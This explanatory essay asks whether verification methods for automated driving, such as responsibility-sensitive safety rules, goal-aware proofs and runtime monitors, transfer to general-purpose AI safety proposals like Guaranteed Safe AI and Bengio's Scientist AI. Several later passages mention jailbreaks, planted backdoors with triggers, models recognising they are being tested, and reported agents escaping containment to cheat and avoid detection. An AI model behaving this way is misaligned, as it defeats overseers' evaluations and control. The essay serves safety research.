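# Whether verification methods for learning-enabled driving transfer to general-purpose AI safety

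## What is verified in automated driving, and what a guarantee means

Verification produces evidence about whether a system behaves acceptably. A learning-enabled driving system is an automated driving system with some components, such as perception or planning, trained from data. These components make verification difficult because nobody can tell from inspecting a trained network what it will do on the next stretch of road. Researchers have still developed working methods for such cars. They prove driving rules safe, search for failures in simulation, and monitor the car as it drives.

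General-purpose AI has less of this to draw on. Developers and outside evaluators judge a language model (a program trained on text to continue whatever text it receives) mostly by scoring its responses to a sample of prompts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as the standard setting, with a procedure called an "oracle" deciding whether each response is safe. The paper takes its definition of safety from the older field. Once a model's output falls into a set of undesired responses, nothing the model writes afterwards repairs the violation, just as a robot cannot undo a collision. A few formal results also exist. *Lumos* (2025), which introduces a language for writing specifications of language-model systems, points to the first certificates for particular behaviours such as fairness and correct question answering, and adds that designing the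 specifications has always been hard.

How far the driving methods can serve language models and language-model agents is an open question. A language-model agent pursues a task by choosing actions, such as running code or calling online services, and neither its tasks nor its surroundings have fixed limits. People who work on driving also see the difficulty. The Shonan Meeting's *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the summary of a research workshop, credits large general-purpose models with new capabilities in perception and reasoning, but says that the same models "introduce significant challenges for testing, verification, and trust assurance". The answer depends on what the driving methods deliver, so it helps to examine one guarantee in full.

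### Specification, world model, verifier

To evaluate a claim that a system is safe, a reader needs to know what counts as safe, in what surroundings the claim applies, who checked it, and how.

The specification is a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. For a car following another, it can be as short as "the rear car's position stays behind the front car's position". The world model is a mathematical description of the surroundings and of how the system's actions change them. For car-following, it is a few equations that calculate positions from speeds and braking rates. The verifier is the procedure that produces evidence that the system meets its specification, relative to the world model. The evidence amounts to a guarantee if it is a proof or a sound bound on the probability of failure, and a guarantee holds only under stated assumptions. Much of the disagreement about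 transfer to general-purpose AI is about these assumptions.

The standard way to limit some of the assumptions in driving is to define an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the makers intend a driving system to operate. In *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, the computer scientist Ichiro Hasuo (2023) frames this as a question of when the automated vehicle can take responsibility, and contrasts two businesses. The operator of a fixed-route bus or taxi knows the whole route and can automate all of it. A company that sells cars to the public has to expect them to be driven on any public road, so it automates only prescribed situations, such as highways, and leaves the rest to the driver. In both businesses, someone has to know the driving scenarios in advance.

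Falsification uses optimisation to search in simulation for an input that makes a system violate its specification. The input might be the moment when another car brakes.

A runtime monitor checks a system's behaviour during operation and can trigger an intervention. This is usually a fallback, a simpler behaviour or state that engineers know to be safe, such as braking to a stop.

### From crash statistics to rules with proofs

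Most arguments for the safety of automated cars contain no proof. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Accelerating social acceptance of self-driving technology*, the mainstream approaches are accident statistics and computer simulation, and both leave open why the result should count as safe enough. Hasuo gives the example of a maker that reports 9.1 crashes per million miles, or a pass on every scenario in a simulated test set. There is no obvious standard for how low the crash rate must be or how extensive the scenario set must be.

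A proof would establish more, but a proof about a whole car in traffic looks out of reach. It would need transparent models of the sensors and control software in that car and every other car, but nobody has such models.

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) avoids this problem by offering a weaker guarantee. RSS is a set of driving rules, stated as formulas, with proofs that they prevent collisions if all parties keep to stated limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), from the driving-technology company Mobileye and its owner Intel, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They rejected the most natural specification, that a self-driving car among human drivers will never be in an accident. They wrote that this was clearly infeasible and named the idea "Utopia". A car with neighbours on every side can't avoid a collision if they close in. They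 instead formalised the legal duty of care, the standard by which a court judges whether a driver was careful enough. They hoped to prove a weaker utopia, in which there are no accidents if everybody follows the rules.

The method treats each vehicle as a black box and imposes a contract on its outward behaviour. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives the general form. A rule is a pair, written for one driving scenario:

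- a safety condition, which mentions only present quantities such as current positions and speeds, so that a computer in the car can check it on the spot;
- a proper response, which is a control strategy such as braking in a set way until the car stands still.

Whenever the condition is true, carrying out the response from that moment on must lead to no collision. The rule therefore reduces a question about future collisions to a measurement in the present, and the mathematics is needed to justify that reduction.

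### The minimum following distance

The oldest and simplest rule covers two cars in a single lane, travelling in the same direction. Its safety condition is that the gap between them exceeds

d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − w²/(2b_max))

where

- v is the current speed of the rear car, the one under the rule, and w is the current speed of the front car;
- ρ (rho) is the response time, the longest the rear car may take before it starts to brake;
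- a is the highest rate at which the rear car can accelerate during that response time;
- b_min is the rate at which the rear car then brakes, which Hasuo describes as its maximum comfortable braking;
- b_max is the hardest emergency braking the front car can manage.

The proper response is to brake at b_min after a delay of at most ρ.

The formula assumes that the front car brakes hard, at b_max. The rear car does the worst it can during its response time ρ, accelerating at its full rate a, and then brakes only comfortably, at b_min. The rear car travels vρ + aρ²/2 before braking. Its speed is then v + ρa, so it needs another (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) to stop. The front car stops within w²/(2b_max), which is subtracted because the rear car can use that stretch of road too. If the front car is much faster, the whole expression can be negative, so the formula takes the maximum of that expression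 and 0.

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 10.4 m and speeds up to 21.5 m/s in the half second before it brakes. It then needs another 57.8 m to stop, while the front car stops in 25 m. The required gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m, which takes a little over two seconds to cover at 20 m/s. With a response time of 1 s, the gap grows to about 63 m. About half of the extra 20 m comes from the additional half second at 20 m/s, and nearly all the rest comes from the higher speed the rear car may have reached by the time it brakes.

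The parameters matter a lot, and they come from traffic law, regional custom and the vehicle's specification rather than from mathematics. Hasuo quotes one set from a study that calibrated the rule on recorded everyday driving (ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2, b_min = 4, b_max = 8). At 20 m/s, these values give a gap of only 34 m.

To show that keeping the distance prevents a collision, the proof only needs to consider the worst case, since milder behaviour by either car leaves more room. Consider the rear car's speed minus the front car's speed. This difference rises during the response time, because the rear car accelerates while the front car brakes. It keeps rising while both cars brake, because the front car brakes harder (the proof needs b_min to be smaller than b_max for this step). Once the front car has stopped, the rear car is faster until it stops too. The difference can therefore pass from negative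 to positive but never back, so once the gap starts to narrow, it cannot widen again. The gap must be smallest either at the start or when the rear car comes to rest. At the start it is positive because d is never below zero. At the end it is positive exactly when the starting gap exceeded the long expression in the formula. If the rear car braked harder than the front one, the gap could be smallest somewhere in between, and checking only these two moments could miss a collision.

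This covers a single braking manoeuvre. Hasuo extends it to a whole trip with a short second theorem. Under this theorem, a trip contains no collision if, at every moment, either some rule's safety condition is true or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began while the matching condition was true.

### The assumptions behind the 43 metres

The formula is roughly school-level mechanics, and its mathematics is beyond dispute. Whether it applies to a given car on a given road depends on assumptions, and the same formula can quantify the effect of changing most of them.

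The guarantee depends first on correct sensing, because the condition uses measured positions and speeds. If the car measures the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 18 m/s, the required gap is about 48 m, and the 43 m gap is 5 m too short. Hasuo identifies neural networks as a major source of perceptual errors in modern driving systems and points to work on rules that tolerate such errors. The basic RSS proof takes the perception network's output as true, which is a problem for anyone who wants to cite it as a proof about learned components.

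The guarantee depends on the rear car braking as hard as the rule assumes. If it manages only 3 m/s² instead of 4, on a wet road for example, it needs 87 m to stop, about 19 m more than the 68 m the rule allowed for.

If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² rather than the assumed 8, the gap is again 5 m short. The rule also excludes events no driver could allow for, such as Hasuo's example of a comet that hits the front car and stops it instantly. The scenario assumes a single lane with traffic in one direction and nobody cutting in, and the formula ignores the length of the cars for simplicity.

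RSS has five informal principles for how drivers should behave in general traffic. Drivers should not hit the car in front, should not cut in recklessly, should treat right of way as something others give them, should take care where visibility is poor, and should avoid any crash they can avoid without causing another. A proof may assume that other cars follow these principles, but the car under the rule must follow them too, so that others can rely on it. The guarantee is therefore partly about blame. The theorem rules out a collision in which everyone kept to the principles, so after a crash investigators can ask who broke them. Hasuo does not expect this to bring accidents to zero, since human drivers will go on breaking the principles.

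Two problems make the theorem hard to apply to a real car. The control software contains numerical optimisation and machine learning, which makes it hard to prove that the software obeys the rules. Every scenario also needs its own rule, so a complete list would need a huge number of them. The usual way around the first problem is a simplex architecture, in which a safety layer leaves the complex controller alone, monitors the safety condition, and takes over with the proper response when a violation is near. This also reduces the second problem, because a layer with an incomplete list of rules still protects the car in the scenarios those rules cover.

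### Goal-aware RSS and the pull-over problem

The most developed attempt to extend the list came from ERATO MMSD (Metamathematics for Systems Design), a Japan Science and Technology Agency project that Hasuo, of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, directed from 2016. The project studied quality assurance for computer-controlled machines, with automated driving as the main example. Its official research period ended in March 2022, and the agency extended the funding to March 2025. The team's work included rewriting the hazard scenarios of ISO 34502, an international standard for assessing automated driving, in a formal language called signal temporal logic (National Institute of Informatics, 2024).

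The team's main contribution to RSS began with a case that the original rules handle badly. In the National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022), a car needs to make an emergency stop on the shoulder, but other vehicles are in the way. A car that only avoids collisions reacts to each neighbour as it comes and never finds an opening, so it hits nobody but fails to stop where it should. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024), which treats the same scenario, calls the original rules "necessary but not enough" for reaching the goal. The case also matters commercially, because a car that lets its driver look away from the road must be able to pull over before it hands control back.

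Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, proposed rules that guarantee a car reaches its goal as well as avoids collisions. Such a rule has to cover a sequence of manoeuvres, and a pen-and-paper proof about a long sequence is easy to get wrong, so they developed a logic for these proofs called differential Floyd–Hoare logic (dFHL).

Ordinary Floyd–Hoare logic is a classic tool for proving programs correct. A statement {A} α {B} means that if condition A holds when program α starts, condition B holds when it ends. A long program can be verified one part at a time, provided the end condition of each part is the start condition of the next. From {A} α {B} and {B} β {C}, one may conclude {A} α; β {C}, where α; β means "run α, then β".

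dFHL makes two additions to handle cars. A car's position changes continuously, so dFHL allows differential equations inside programs ("while the speed is above zero, let the speed fall at 4 m/s² and let the position change at the current speed"). The car must also avoid collisions throughout the manoeuvre, so each statement has a fourth part. {A} α {B} : S means that if α starts in A, it terminates, B is true when it does, and S is true throughout. This is an RSS rule when A is the safety condition, α is the proper response and S is "no collision". B adds the goal to the rule. To handle the differential equations, the prover looks for one quantity that cannot change sign while the car moves, which shows that S persists, and another that keeps falling, which shows that the manoeuvre finishes.

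In the pull-over example, the road has two driving lanes and a shoulder, numbered Lane 3. The automated car starts in Lane 1 and must stop at a marked point on the shoulder. Two other cars are in Lane 2, and one is ahead in Lane 1. The automated car can either accelerate and merge in front of the neighbouring car, at the risk of overrunning the stopping point, or brake and merge behind it.

Hasuo's derivation works backwards from the goal. In the final sub-scenario, the car is already on the shoulder and has to stop at the mark. In the one before, it changes from Lane 2 to the shoulder, and in the one before that, from Lane 1 to Lane 2. That change follows a phase in which the car adjusts its speed and opens up enough distance to merge. The tree has one branch for merging in front of the neighbouring car and another for merging behind it. Each sub-scenario has its own goal and its own list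 of cars to keep away from.

The team then writes candidate manoeuvres for every sub-scenario and computes what must be true at the start of each, working backwards from the last. For instance, a car braking at 4 m/s² from 10 m/s needs 12.5 m to stop, so the preceding lane change must end on the shoulder at least 12.5 m before the mark where the car has to stop. That requirement becomes part of the lane change's goal, which produces a requirement on the phase before, and so on back to the present positions and speeds. Each branch yields its own conditions. Under the finished rule, the car still has a way out if the conditions for at least one branch are true, and the proper response is that branch's chain of manoeuvres.

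The guarantee of arrival also depends on the other cars keeping a constant speed, which is a strong assumption because real drivers don't. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by combining two rules. While the other cars hold their speed, the goal-aware rule applies, and the theorem guarantees that the car will stop on the shoulder and keep the RSS distance throughout. If one of them changes speed, the plain collision-avoidance rule takes over, and the theorem guarantees only the distance. Even this weaker guarantee assumes that no other car runs into this one from behind. To express these guarantees properly, the paper extends the logic again so that each formula separates assumptions about the surroundings from guarantees about the car.

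Tracking which assumptions each guarantee depends on is tedious, but it lets a reader see which guarantees still hold when a particular assumption fails, which crash statistics don't show.

### Simulations with a prototype planner

Eberhart and colleagues tested the stacked rules in simulation around a research planner from Mazda. At each time step, the planner generates many short candidate paths and picks the best by a fixed cost function. The planner is therefore not learned, and the experiment does not test learning directly. However, the proof treats the planner as a black box and assumes only that it cannot skip a lane, so the theorem would also cover a neural network in its place.

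The runs varied the stopping position, the starting positions and speeds, and whether and when the other cars braked. There were no collisions. The car reached the shoulder in every setting where the other cars did not brake, as the theorem guarantees. The paper does not report the number of runs, so the absence of collisions is weak statistical evidence and mainly shows that the software does what the proof describes.

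Two runs in which another car braked are more informative, because the theorem does not guarantee arrival in that case. The controlled car started at 0 m, travelling at 14 m/s. The others started at −2 m, 30 m and 90 m, travelling at 10 m/s. In one run the stopping point was at 180 m, and the car that started at 30 m braked for half a second at 3 m/s². The goal-aware rule had already begun to accelerate the controlled car to merge ahead of its neighbour. The braking violated the constant-speed assumption, so the plain rule took over and the controlled car slowed down in its lane. When the braking ended, the goal-aware rule resumed control and completed the original plan, which was still safe. In the other run the stopping point was at 120 m, and the same car braked for two seconds, slowing from 10 to 4 m/s. Merging in front was no longer safe, so the goal-aware rule switched to its other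 branch, and the controlled car braked, merged behind, and again stopped at the mark.

Hasuo shows what each layer contributes by running the planner alone, with the original RSS rule, and with the goal-aware rule. In one traffic situation, the planner alone made a hazardous cut-in. With the original rule it was safe but never reached the shoulder, and with the goal-aware rule it braked, merged behind, and reached the shoulder. In another situation, all three versions arrived safely, but the first two were slow, while the goal-aware version accelerated and merged in front. These results are evidence against the common suspicion that provably safe cars must be overcautious, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two hand-picked situations.

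### Coverage and standards

Hasuo estimates that producing such rules takes about one person-month per scenario, while the National Institute of Informatics gives a figure of a few weeks. Different traffic laws and customs require different rules. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to intersections, which required developing the proof technique further, not just adding another scenario.

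Hasuo's answer to the size of the task is that a proved rule stays proved. Each rule is therefore a lasting common asset, and makers can widen a car's operational design domain as the rules accumulate. This is right about the theorems but less clearly right about the numbers in them. If a new generation of cars brakes at 10 m/s², a following distance computed with b_max = 8 is too short, because the theorem is still valid but its assumption about braking no longer matches the traffic.

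The RSS rules are not specific to any maker or model, which makes them suitable for standards. The most relevant standard here is IEEE 2846, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which covers the assumptions that safety models for automated vehicles make about other road users. Hasuo singles out the work towards it among several standardisation efforts in which people advocate RSS. The National Institute of Informatics reported in 2022 that discussions were under way at the IEEE and that Intel was applying RSS to its products. Hasuo would like makers to show compliance with such rules before they sell a car. These accounts describe advocacy, discussion and voluntary use, but not a regulator making the 43 metres a condition of sale.

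Members of the project have also considered other machines, and Eberhart and colleagues report interest from robotics and the drone industry. A slide in Hasuo's 2024 talk on software for manufacturing and automated driving, *製造業の現場と自動運転の未来を支えるソフトウェア技術*, lists generative AI alongside self-driving cars as an invasive new technology that society will need help to accept. The slide also contrasts explainable safety claims with black-box ones. The rules and proofs in the talk are all about cars.

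## The case that the methods extend to general-purpose AI

The division of a safety claim into specification, world model and verifier does not depend on roads or vehicles, and some researchers want to apply it to AI of every kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this proposal most fully. Its seventeen authors include machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist Stuart Russell, physicist Max Tegmark and formal verification specialist Sanjit Seshia. David Dalrymple wrote from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has its own programme in this area.

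Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is their name for a family of proposals to equip AI systems with quantitative guarantees. A system belongs to the family if a world model, a specification and a verifier together produce such a guarantee, under three conditions:

- The specification encodes how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. It may do so with a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an asymptotic guarantee, which is one that becomes reliable only as the computation grows without limit.
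- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it errs towards including too much.

The last condition requires far more than the car-following rule, which covers only two cars in one lane and excludes comets by assumption. Whether anyone can model the surroundings of an AI with no fixed domain is disputed. The authors reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

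### Checking an action before it happens

In a GS AI system, the AI proposes an output instead of acting on the world directly. The world model describes what would happen if the system released the output, and the specification determines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier then tries to prove that the outcome will be acceptable, or that the chance of an unacceptable one is below a set bound. The system releases the output only if the verifier succeeds. Otherwise, it withholds the output and, where doing nothing would be dangerous, switches to a fallback.

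A verifier needs a world model to check rules about outcomes. Without one, it can only check relations between inputs and outputs, such as "never print this DNA sequence". Checking a rule against making pathogens requires a model of what sequences do in the body.

The main reason to expect verification methods to transfer is that they don't require anyone to understand the AI whose proposals they check. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers build that AI and whether anyone can interpret it. The simplex architecture in driving likewise puts a safety layer around a controller that nobody can verify.

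In RSS, though, people prove a rule once, and afterwards the car only compares the gap in front of it with a minimum safe distance. An agent with open-ended tasks will keep proposing actions for which nobody has prepared a rule, so the verifier may need a new proof each time. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do this proving. They suggest training a system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover, so that it learns little about the outside world and has little opportunity to seek power. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the period ends, because it is easier to prove that a system is safe for the next hour than for all time.

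They expect verification to take less work over time, as does Hasuo, who calls proved driving rules a lasting asset. Developers can reuse specifications and proof methods for the next model, whereas they have to repeat thorough testing for each one.

### The three ladders

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for world models, specifications and verifiers separately, by how much safety each option would provide if it worked.

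| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The verdicts of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | Natural-language text that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
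| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Test templates filled in at random |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logical formulas in which neural networks define some terms | Black-box fuzzing, which uses each response to choose the next input |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written formulas whose parts humans have audited | White-box fuzzing, which also uses the system's internal states |
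| 6 | | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Level 6 combined with white-box fuzzing |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

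Verification practices in driving sit at different levels of the ladders. The RSS specification, "no collision", is at level 3. Its proof is at level 9, and arguably at level 10 because a patient reader can follow it in a few minutes. Falsification is at level 4, or level 5 when the search uses the network's internals. A pass on a fixed set of simulated scenarios is at level 2.

The world model is harder to place. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models, including those for self-driving cars, at level 4 or 5 of their scale. The RSS equations fit their description of level 3 better, because experts can audit every term but nobody has derived from the laws of physics that the car in front will brake at no more than 8 m/s².

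"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" requires a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10 for strong guarantees. This rules out much of what the driving industry does. A falsification tool, for example, can run for a month without finding a failure and still give no figure for how much of the input space it has missed. The requirement is also stricter than the definition of GS AI, which admits the asymptotic guarantees at levels 6 and 7. A system can therefore qualify as GS AI and still lack the assurance that GS AI's advocates want for dangerous systems.

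*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should build a symbolic abstraction of its surroundings while it learns to predict them, so that a verifier can reason about the abstraction. It cites existing methods for measuring the error such an abstraction introduces. The proposal is still a research vision, and no one has yet combined the components it cites in one general agent.

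### From the rulebook to the DNA synthesiser

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, and driving is the most detailed. The task is to design a driving system that meets a full specification in listed scenarios and a smaller core specification everywhere else.

The full specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, though some pairs may be left unranked. For example, a rule against hitting people could outrank a rule against crossing a lane marking. Each rule can take whatever mathematical form suits it, such as a cost function, a bound on a probability, or a requirement on how distance changes over time.

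The world model is a set of scenarios, each containing models of the car's other components, the surrounding vehicles and people, the road layout, the weather and the time of day. The authors expect these models to be probabilistic, with experts writing some parts and a learning algorithm fitting others to data. They mention that Scenic, a programming language for describing such scenarios, has had some success.

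Runtime monitors check whether the car is still inside its operational design domain. If the car is about to leave it, a backup system takes over. The backup has fewer requirements and assumes less about the surroundings. The stacked rules that Eberhart and colleagues tested are a small working version of this arrangement, with plain collision avoidance as the backup.

The DNA example has the same parts. A "bioengineering agent" receives a request to synthesise a sequence. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and to accept those that would benefit health. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each sequence, the agent must verify that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound.

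This case is favourable for transfer because the output is a yes or a no, and a refusal is usually a safe fallback. Nearly all the difficulty is in the world model. Basic mechanics predicts the outcome of braking for two cars in a lane, but no comparable formula predicts what an arbitrary protein will do in a human body. The bound is therefore only as reliable as the model used in place of such a formula.

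Medical diagnosis fits much less well. The specification requires precise diagnoses, insight into causes and effective treatment, which gives a verifier little to check. The world model has to cover the human body and its environment. The example has no monitor or backup, and it is unclear what a backup would do, since withholding advice from a sick patient can also cause harm.

Translating a program from C to Rust, another of the eight, is arguably easier to specify than driving. The new program must behave like the old one and contain none of the vulnerabilities on a given list, and the world model only has to cover the permitted inputs and an attacker's abilities. A language model can do this translation, so general-purpose AI is not always harder to verify than a car. The difficulty of verification depends more on the task than on how general the model is.

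According to the proposal, the architecture carries over, with new contents for each domain. The proposal also borrows an idea from Seshia's work on driving. Nobody can write a formula for "correctly recognises a pedestrian", but engineers can write one for the whole car, such as a minimum distance from every pedestrian. Similarly, it might be possible to specify the effects of a larger system even if the language model inside it can't be specified. A chatbot's specification would depend on specifying "harm" in general, which the proposal leaves as an open problem, though it suggests several approaches.

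### Why its advocates think testing is not enough

A difficult form of verification is worth pursuing only if easier ones fall short. Dalrymple and colleagues first argue that testing can miss rare failures. They accept that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles on the same kind of road. This remains uncertain because, if failures strike independently, a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. It takes about three million failure-free miles to reach 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million. Even then, the result holds only while conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them.

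Better testing methods can tighten the bounds on failure rates. If two detectors each miss an obstacle at most once in 1,000 cases, and they fail independently, both will miss it at most once in a million. Cameras and laser sensors may fail independently because they work on different physical principles. This is less likely for two language models that learned from much the same text, so multiplying failure probabilities transfers poorly to them.

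Adversaries are a bigger problem for language models than for cars. Testers try only a sample of the possible inputs, so an attacker can search for the worst one and needs to succeed only once. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor that changes the model's behaviour when given a certain trigger, and hide it so well that finding it without the trigger would amount to breaking a cryptographic code.

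A system might also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Every empirical evaluation assumes that test inputs resemble those in use, and a model that can tell them apart can break this assumption without any change in the outside world. Researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop safer AI, tested whether language models can detect changes to their own processing. They disturbed the internal activations of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence. They either masked some activations, a training technique called dropout, or added random noise. When asked which sentence was affected, the models often answered with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell dropout from noise. A model might therefore detect traces of training in its own processing, whatever the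 data looks like. The experiment does not show a model using this ability to deceive anyone.

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes incidents from the preceding months, outside the laboratory, in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. A car's perception network has no comparable motive to look good in a simulator, so the argument that tests are insufficient is stronger for general-purpose agents than for the cars the methods come from.

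Dalrymple and colleagues cite the history of bridges. In the 1870s, a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, but after engineers developed a deeper theory of loads and materials, fewer than 0.4% collapsed per decade. The comparison supports looking for an equivalent theory for AI, but it doesn't show that one exists or that a proof is available.

### Proof as the only route to control

Two of the seventeen authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, had earlier made the stronger claim, in *Provably safe systems* (2023), that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that, since computers have finitely many states, if a safety property of a computer has no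 proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently capable AI may find that way, and a malicious one will exploit it.

If a computer is treated as a finite machine, a system that cannot be proved safe even in principle is unsafe. Either every reachable state is safe, in which case listing them all would prove it, or some sequence of inputs leads to an unsafe state. But a machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with about 2,470 digits, so verifiers may never find a proof that exists, and adversaries may never find a flaw that exists. The theorem therefore does not show that an AI will exploit the flaw, which is a judgement about how good the attackers will be.

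Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to control in their title, but at one point in the text they call it possibly the only *guaranteed* solution. The weaker claim is much easier to accept because they count only a proof as a guarantee.

Their more practical suggestion is that people can choose to build systems that are easy to verify. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that no one has to run the network once it has learned something. AI would discover an algorithm, and a person or another AI would rewrite it as ordinary software. One way is to have a language model write the code. Another is to extract the algorithm directly from a trained network using mechanistic interpretability, which analyses the network's internal workings. The result would be proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets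 its specification.

Such proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. A checker for MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. Nobody has to trust the AI that found a proof, because a false proof will fail the check whatever the AI's intentions. When Tegmark and Omohundro made their case in 2023, they had to extrapolate from systems that could prove 82.6% of MetaMath's theorems. AI has since become far better at proving theorems, so this part of their case now looks much stronger. They wanted humans to keep control of the specification, with AI assistance, and better provers do not determine what it should contain.

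They would enforce all this with "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks an action against a formal rule before allowing it. A graphics processor would not run code without a valid proof, and a DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety. Someone planning a biological attack would have to get past such checks at the design stage, in the data centre, in the laboratory and on the drone meant to spread the virus.

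Rewriting networks as code has a limit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, including the distillation of learned knowledge into verified code, but notes that a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket could not write down how they recognise their own mother. Engineers can likewise express a car's braking rules in code, but recognising a pedestrian in the rain is more like recognising a relative, and RSS already assumes that the car can do this. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that an AI may need to be generally intelligent before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and that by then it may be too late.

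Tegmark and Omohundro also assume much more dangerous agents than RSS does. They want proofs that hold against an adversary more intelligent than any human and limited only by physics and mathematics. General-purpose AI safety could borrow the technique of proof from driving, but driving has no proofs that strong.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio has proposed a different approach within the same family, an AI that predicts harm and has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced this design, called Scientist AI, and described its use as a guardrail that would check every action another agent proposed and block or replace any whose predicted harm exceeded a threshold. The paper left open whether this would guarantee absolute safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals.

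Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, LawZero announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million, which will help pay for a Berlin office and a partnership on Canadian computing capacity (LawZero, 2026).

The main theoretical result so far is the safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It centres on a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed body of data. The data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, a property called consequence invariance. Separate code that people can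 audit carries out any actions.

Before that code releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the risk of a designated harmful event H. The measure is

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), with logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where Q is the Predictor's probability. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, and puts the chance that revealing this figure would lead to harm at 30%, so the user gets no answer. If the risk without an answer were 1%, say, then Δ would be −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75, which means that the release multiplies the odds of harm by about 42.

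A guardrail like this is useless if the Predictor itself underestimates harm, and the paper's central theorem addresses that possibility. It groups all possible Predictors into bands by how well they score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

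The proof takes a few lines because the bound holds within each band and therefore on average. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented for illustration, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

The paper argues instead that R should be tiny, because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In its example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical turns in each conversation. If 1% of Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20000. The paper states that the theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption, because a Predictor with a single blind spot for slow, friendly manipulation could get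 all 10,000 turns wrong. The argument for a small R needs a way to rule out such shared causes, and the paper lists bounds on R for specific threats as future work.

A similar gap separates one answer from many, because Scientist AI has no counterpart yet to Hasuo's theorem about whole trips. A thousand answers that each raise the risk by less than α may together raise it a great deal, so Bengio and colleagues have to assume, or check separately for each deployment, that the total stays acceptable. Their theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or dangers that even an ideal reasoner could not infer from the data.

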